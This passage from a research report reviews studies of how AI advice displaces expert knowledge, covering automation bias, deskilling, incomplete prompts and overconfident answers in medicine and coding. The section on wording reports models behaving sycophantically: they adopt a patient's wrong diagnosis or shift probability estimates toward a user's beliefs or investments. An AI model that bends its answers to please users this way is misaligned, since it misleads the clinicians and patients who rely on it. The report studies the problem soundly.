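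Avoiding effort is a less convincing explanation for the methotrexate case, because recalling a familiar interaction takes only a few seconds. The physician would first need a reason to search her memory, and a fluent plan may not give her one. Effort best explains why people skip a check when they know what it would involve, while the Einstellung effect best explains why they don't check when nothing prompts them to. Paying experts for accuracy or giving them more time should therefore help more when they already know what they would have to check.

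### A ready answer makes people feel they know

An expert working without a model can also decide that she doesn't know enough to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro describe five experiments on how a language model's advice affects that decision. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

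In the first experiment, with 314 participants, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants and prerecorded wrong answers. This time the rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, these participants saw a reminder of the payment rules before every question, and in the fourth, the advice also appeared automatically.

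| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, advice on request, payment reminders | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically, payment reminders | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
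| | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was about 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI gave the right answer about a third as often.

The share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it across the unpaid groups, and this fall is the most important evidence of knowledge displacement. If the advice had only led people to replace "don't know" with a wrong answer, the share of correct answers would have stayed the same. As Marcoccia and colleagues argue, some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

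Payment made people request advice less often when they had the choice. It also reduced the accuracy gap between people with and without AI, from 17 percentage points to 11 in the third experiment and from 20 to 13 in the fourth. In the second experiment, where participants read the payment rule only once, the gap hardly changed. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. The improvement supports this, though most of the gap remained.

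The extra answers would also have cost participants money. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. Based on the rates in the third experiment, paid participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

One objection is that participants had little way of knowing how bad the advice was. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia might reasonably trust one here, and it is sensible to decline fewer questions when a good source is available. The experiments show the harm done by misplaced trust, but they can't show that people were careless. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether willingness to decline falls as far when the advice is usually right.

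Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an appealing wrong answer that people can usually correct by thinking a little longer. The researchers secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated the pattern. Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*.

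Shaw and Nave describe AI as a "System 3" alongside the fast and slow systems of thought in popular psychology. That theory isn't necessary to explain the experimental results, because automation bias already predicts that people will follow a machine even when it is wrong. Someone who accepts an answer without scrutiny may have surrendered her judgment, or she may have decided that checking would take too much effort.

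None of these participants took part as experts. They knew few of the film answers, and nobody would suffer if they were wrong. A physician has more knowledge to set against bad advice, probably knows better when a question is beyond her, and has far more than 10 cents at stake. But she may use a model that is usually right, which gives her good reason to stop questioning it. These experiments establish that a ready answer can displace knowledge and raise confidence, but we can infer little about physicians or lawyers from their percentages. This report later covers evidence closer to expert work, including a study in which analysts repeated an AI agent's arguments as their own.

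### When unused knowledge may fade

An expert who lets a model do part of her work for months may lose the ability to do it herself. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an image-recognition system, not a language model, marks possible growths on the video while the endoscopist examines the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from before and after its introduction. They looked at the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

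The rate fell from 28.4% in 795 unassisted colonoscopies during the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in 648 during the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Inexperience doesn't explain it, because the 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

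But the researchers had no comparison centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The fall in detection was also largest in centres that started with high rates, some of which may have been unusually high by chance.

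Colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the earlier unassisted rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the endoscopists in those trials had become worse at working without it. However, a change in workload or patients could also have lowered both rates.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months and thought the endoscopists might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggested that people become less motivated and focused when they are used to having support, and cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that clinicians' attention shifts to other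 parts of the job when a tool reliably takes one over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

A simple model of skill shows why the speed matters. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, applies an equation from the economists Caosun and Aral to the Polish study:

dS/dt = κ[S_max(1 − u) − S]

Here S is a person's skill, S_max is the level that full practice would sustain, u is the share of work done with AI, and κ sets how fast skill adjusts. In this model, someone who uses AI for half of her work drifts toward half of her full skill. In the Polish centres, AI assisted about 53% of colonoscopies after its introduction. If detection is proportional to skill, a fall of a fifth in three months implies a κ of about 2 per year. Detection would then drop to roughly 15% within a year, which seems implausible for such experienced people, whereas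 attention can change in a day. Catrinescu reads the study as a case of eroding skill but concedes that it was too short to rule out a reversible change in behaviour.

A Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of skill look less likely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. For the less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

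The two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the AI. There are other explanations, though. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the system, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced group had, on average, more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. The Polish pattern of switching back and forth is probably more relevant to most professionals who use language models.

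People can also fail to develop a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17%). The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the ability to find errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and solved them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those developers learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

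Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Seven developers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who had the AI write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, and Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, says the results don't establish whether the gap predicts long-term skill.

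More than half of these developers had been coding for at least seven years, but all were beginners with Trio. The trial therefore shows that AI can prevent experienced people from learning something new, not that it erodes what they already know. A larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Catrinescu describes, found a similar effect in nearly a thousand high-school students. Students who practised with unrestricted access to a model did 17% worse on a later unassisted mathematics exam than those who practised without it. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working did not lower their results.

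Researchers could distinguish lost skill from unused knowledge by giving experts a cue after a period of AI use. An endoscopist who misses a growth in routine work but finds it when someone asks her to search the same video carefully still has the skill. If she still can't find it, but could have a year earlier, she has lost some of that skill. The colonoscopy studies measured only routine detection, so their results don't distinguish between these cases. Researchers could also test the physician this way. If she can immediately explain why trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate, a well-timed reminder might have prevented her mistake, but if she no longer remembers, she needs to relearn it.

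## How a prompt can leave relevant knowledge out

The mistake in the methotrexate case began when the physician described the infection to the language model and left out the patient's arthritis drug. The model's training may well have covered the interaction between trimethoprim and methotrexate, but it couldn't have included this patient's medications. The physician had to provide that fact, either in the prompt or in answer to a question from the model, unless the model could look it up in the patient's record.

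Much of what experts know about a case isn't written down. A lawyer knows how a particular judge treats late filings, and a physician may have a vague doubt about whether a patient takes her tablets. Giving the model access to a patient's record or a firm's files helps with recorded facts, but it doesn't provide unrecorded doubts or tacit knowledge, which experts use but rarely put into words.

### From the case to the prompt

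An expert has to shorten a case to fit it into a prompt, for example by reducing a fifteen-minute consultation to two lines, and must guess which details matter before seeing an answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out when they use deep research agents, which are language models that search for sources and write long reports with citations. Over two weeks, the team collected conversations between one of these agents and three junior researchers. They then compared the first and last versions of questions that the junior researchers had rewritten after reading an answer.

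In 176 of 203 cases, the last version of the question contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. People had a reason to rewrite all of these questions, so the figures don't measure how often first questions are incomplete.

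The junior researchers may also have learned some of the missing terms from the first answer. An expert is more likely to omit something she already knows, because it seems too obvious to mention or because nothing reminds her of it. The physician normally thinks of methotrexate when she chooses an antibiotic. If she asks a model to choose, she only has to describe the infection, so she may never think of the methotrexate. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how an expert can omit a fact she knows is important.

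When a prompt leaves out relevant knowledge, the model fills the gap with something typical. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a simulated consultation in which a model asked one question about weakness, facial drooping and how long the episode had lasted, then wrote a clinical note. The note listed high blood pressure, diabetes and drugs for both, although the patient had mentioned none of them. Most assumptions are harder to spot, because the model doesn't write them down and just recommends a treatment that would suit a typical patient.

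### One patient, two prompts

The table follows the methotrexate case through two invented prompts. The physician has the same knowledge in both.

| Step | Bare question | Question with the decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| What the physician knows | The patient takes methotrexate, which makes trimethoprim dangerous | The same |
| What she types | "Treatment plan for an uncomplicated urinary infection, woman of 62, no allergies" | The same, plus "takes methotrexate weekly for arthritis" |
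| What the model has to assume | No other drug affects the choice | Her kidneys work normally |
| What it recommends | Trimethoprim, with a dose, a duration and a follow-up date | Nitrofurantoin, if her kidney function allows it, and no trimethoprim |
| What the physician sees | A complete plan that doesn't mention interactions | A warning, and a reason to check her kidney function |

In the bare version, the knowledge is lost between the first row and the second. The plan is a reasonable answer to the question she typed, so a model that knew more pharmacology might recommend the same drug unless it also asked about her other medicines. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) similarly concludes from tests on two health tasks that some failures may occur because the question lacks a fact about the patient, even when the model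 has the necessary medical knowledge.

The second prompt still omits the patient's kidney function, but this time the answer makes the omission clear. A cautious model might add a general reminder about interactions when answering the bare prompt. That could be enough to jog the physician's memory, though physicians would probably learn to skip a reminder that appeared on every plan.

She can still catch the problem when she reads the plan, so leaving methotrexate out of the prompt is not yet knowledge displacement. Suppose physicians omit such a fact from 30% of prompts, the model's reply includes a question about it in 10% of those cases, and physicians notice the problem in half of the rest. They would sign a dangerous plan in 13.5% of cases (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50). If the reply included that question half the time, the figure would fall to 7.5%. Someone who didn't think of methotrexate while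 writing the prompt may be especially likely to miss it while reading the answer, so a colleague might be better at checking the plan.

### Why the gap stays hidden

Language models often fail to ask for the information they need. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, each lacking information needed for a definite answer. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also tended to stop asking too early. The models answered the logic problems correctly when given all the missing facts, so their reasoning was not the obstacle.

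To test how missing details affect finished reports, Wen and colleagues removed details from nearly 900 research questions and gave the full and shortened versions to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents most often answered the shortened questions with no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. Reports on the shortened questions covered less of what the original questions required, especially when the scope or technical terms had been removed. But their citations were not significantly less accurate. An expert who checks the sources may therefore confirm that they support the report without noticing that it answers a different question.

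Reports in which the agent stated an assumption often lost more quality than those in which it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the agents noticed mainly the larger gaps, which would have reduced quality more anyway. Stating the assumption still helps an expert, because it gives her something to correct.

Asking the same question again may not reveal the gap either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of a set of incompletely described coding tasks. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs behaved identically. Matching answers can mean that the model made the same assumption each time.

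A model should at least become less certain when information is missing. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested whether this happens with simulated headache patients. Given a full history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. Given only 20% of the history, it listed no more possibilities, still about 5.3 on average. They also asked it whether to order certain tests, with "inappropriate to decide" as a possible answer. GPT-5.2 chose that answer in 5.2% of cases with a full history and in only 13.8% with most of the history missing.

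One of those tests was a lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord. When doctors suspect bleeding around the brain, the decision to do one depends on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began. When the transcript didn't include that time, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini still gave a firm yes or no.

Clinicians seem more willing than language models to leave a question open. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports that, for 16 interviews with simulated psychiatric patients, clinicians marked about half of the fields on an evaluation form as unclear or not addressed, while a language model marked far fewer that way.

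Newer models sometimes recognise when a prompt is missing information, but the evidence is limited. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and gave the rest to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One independent clinician judged that 26 of 50 replies handled the missing information appropriately, and another judged that 35 did. Of the 33 different prompts behind those replies, 14 were still answerable after the cut, which made them poor tests of whether a model notices missing information.

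Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, attribute such failures to training, which teaches models to continue probable text and to be helpful but not to look for what a patient hasn't mentioned. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and several of them work for a company called Atman Labs. If they are right, different training or instructions should help. There is some evidence for this, as the model in *ResidencyRL* took a much fuller history after further training in simulated consultations.

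A large trial also supports letting the model ask. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four versions interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and one let the user lead. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. But the questions have to be good ones, because Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history reduced its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. (Prompts that restore a model's caution about causal claims belong with the later evidence on prompting.)

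### What members of the public left out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with people using the same models. The 1,298 participants were members of the UK public, not medical experts. Each read a description of a patient in everyday life, such as someone with a sudden severe headache, then decided what care the patient needed and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

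When the researchers gave the full description directly to the models, the models' output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants using a model. Participants using a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

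Missing information explains part of this drop. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Participants had read a description that contained all the facts, but without medical training they had little way of knowing which ones mattered.

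But more of the gap between the models' score and the participants' arose after the models had answered. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So roughly 26 of the gap's 60 percentage points arose because no relevant condition came up, and at least 34 arose because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the models had mentioned it. Choosing was hard, because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

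An expert would probably do better on both counts, since she has a better idea of which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject. The models also date from 2024. What carries over is the method of comparing a model that has the whole case with the same model when a person has to describe it. Simulated users are a poor substitute for this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. (A data-science task with a missing label, described later, shows how omitted context matters outside medicine.)

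### How wording steers the answer

A prompt can include every relevant fact and still push the model toward a particular answer. "Which antibiotic would suit this patient?" leaves the choice open, while "I'm starting her on trimethoprim, what dose?" treats it as settled. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the replies. Experts may do this more subtly by typing their conclusion and leaving out their doubts, so the model works from an account that sounds more certain than they are.

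Leading prompts are risky because they make sycophancy more likely. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. Claiming to be an expert may make little difference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in which users' opinions could override a model's knowledge regardless of the expertise they claimed.

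The user's apparent role can affect what a model discloses. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, wrote 60 clinical cases both as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. Models shared more in the doctor's version. Where safety training conflicted with medical need, they were about 13 percentage points less likely to include a critical action in the patient's version. A physician who types a quick, informal question could therefore get a less complete answer than if her question showed she was a doctor.

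*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested sycophancy in simulated consultations based on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the biased version, the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it, but the contradictory facts remained in the conversation. After three rounds, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

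| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

Between 47% and 81% of the first six models' errors matched the patient's wrong diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected if errors fell at random among the three wrong options. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's diagnosis, and it would have attracted more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the effect.

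o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, hardly suffered when it ran the whole consultation itself. But when it only read a transcript of GPT-4o's consultation with the biased patient, it scored 72.8%. With a neutral patient, the same arrangement scored 85.2%. So much of the damage was already in the transcript, which suggests that a strong model can't always repair a slanted account of a case. Instructions to the model helped only modestly. The most consistent one, to consider all relevant medical aspects, recovered 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

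These models are all old, and the patient was unusually stubborn. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their design may overestimate the effect in ordinary consultations. An expert's mistaken hunch could have the same effect as the patient's self-diagnosis, but the study didn't test that.

More recent models still shift toward the user's view. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to estimate the probability of uncertain events, with and without a statement of the user's beliefs or financial interests. They scored the average shift toward the user as a percentage of the largest shift possible. Scores ranged from 9, for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to 35. If a model would otherwise estimate the chance of an event at 40%, its estimate for a user who expects the event would rise to about 45% at a score of 9 and to 61% at a score of 35.

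A model can sensibly shift its answer a little toward a user's belief, because the user may know something the model doesn't, but a user's investments are not evidence of that kind. Sycophancy scores depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that turning an assertion into a question can substantially change the result, so a model that scores low for sycophancy on forecasts may still accept a physician's mistaken diagnosis.

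### What coding sessions suggest about expertise

If missing context and leading questions make a model's answers much worse, people who know their subject should get more out of a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests for this pattern in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, which could be in accounting or biology as well as programming.

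Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success meant that Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than a background in software, since people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%.

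This fits the idea that experts supply context a novice would leave out, but usage data can't show that expertise caused the success. Expertise wasn't randomly assigned, and experts may choose more manageable tasks or set up their projects better. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, which removes some of these differences but not those that don't appear in a transcript.

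The ratings are also a problem because Claude judged expertise and success from the same conversation. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons may make the user look like a novice, and experts may be more likely to run the tests that count as proof of success. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. A program can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem when the prompt leaves out a decisive fact.

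Even if expertise causes success, the data don't show at which stage it helps. An expert might write a fuller prompt, or write a poor one but recognise a bad result more quickly. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving experts the same cases and randomly deciding whether the model receives the decisive fact. If experts did equally well either way, their advantage would come mainly from checking the answer.

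## Evidence from medicine

A language model can give a physician a wrong answer even when the physician describes the case completely. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors respond to such answers by planting errors in ChatGPT's advice and randomly choosing which doctors would see them.

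### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

The participants were 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case descriptions. The researchers provided GPT-4o's recommendations, which the physicians could choose to consult alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

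Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

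Subtracting these averages gives gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report adjusted differences of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). An adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would be if they were otherwise alike. It can be larger than the raw gap if the group with flawed advice had some advantage, such as easier cases or stronger physicians.

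An uneven mix of easy and hard cases can hide part of the harm from flawed advice. In an invented example, flawed advice lowers scores by 14 points on every case, and physicians with sound advice average 90% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones. If easy cases make up half of the results with sound advice but 62% of the results with flawed advice, the two averages are 80% and 68.4%. The raw gap is then 11.6 points, although the true effect is 14. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily produce an imbalance of this kind.

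Even the adjusted figure probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it averages over all six cases and three of them had no planted error. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case. The figure also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises new research for doctors. If the rest lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it would be about 40 points per flawed case. Both calculations assume that the planted errors didn't affect performance on the cases without them. A physician who spotted an error might have started to reject good advice too, in which case part of the loss was due to under-reliance.

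The trial firmly establishes that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice. It is less clear whether wrong advice displaced the physicians' own knowledge, because no group worked without advice. The 90.5% in the other group doesn't measure what the physicians knew, since ChatGPT had offered them its unaltered answers. Some of those who followed a planted error may not have had a better answer of their own. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained group. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

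### Experience and time pressure

The best-known evidence on how experience affects over-reliance comes from breast imaging and doesn't involve a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system was a simulation that suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings on a mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

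The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the field. The very experienced group had only five members, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate.

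Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Too high a category tends to lead to extra tests or a biopsy, while too low a category can leave a cancer untreated. A radiologist who isn't sure may find it safer to accept the higher category, so some of this deference could be caution.

The radiologists never read these mammograms without a suggestion, so it is hard to say how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

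The readers missed cancers that they usually found when working alone, so this small study shows knowledge displacement more directly than either of the larger experiments. However, the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a milder result in pathology, using an AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts did the task alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working image-recognition model. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

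The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert switched from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

This 7% isn't comparable with the mammography results because its denominator includes every assessment, even those where the AI was right. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in only 100 of the 560 assessments, experts gave up a correct answer in 38% of the cases where they could have. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who gives an image 27% one week and the same image 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold through ordinary inconsistency.

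Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the resulting estimates further from the truth. The experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight when they were short of time. Overall, the prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. Since accuracy improved, much of the shift toward the AI's prediction was probably sensible.

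Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a physician's confidence in an assisted answer is weak evidence that she reached it independently.

Experience seems to protect people by giving them something to compare the advice with. It may help less when they see the advice before forming a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a model when its recommendation came first. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. (A trial that varied the order in which physicians and a model gave their diagnoses belongs with the later evidence on prompting.)

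### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In practice, a physician can also find out that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 participants to test whether doctors do this. They recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and relied on participants' own statements that they worked as doctors. Participants reported an average of 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

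The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

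In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The drug's true effectiveness was the difference between these rates, or 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
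| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the AI's labels made them look correct. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, she would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. If she looked only at which patients got better, she would conclude that the AI was right, although her own treatment decisions had created the difference. To discover the error, she had to compare recovery rates between the treated patients in each group.

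The evidence was easier to interpret in the second experiment. The average doctor left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen roughly 18 of them recover, but still rated the useless drug as moderately effective. In both experiments, the ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported how often patients recovered on the drug instead of how much it helped. That wouldn't explain their lower ratings for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often when treated.

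An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, which did not describe the classification as AI-based, found the same pattern in members of the public. The new experiments did not include a group given labels from another source or a group given no labels, so they don't isolate an effect of AI. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on whom they treated.

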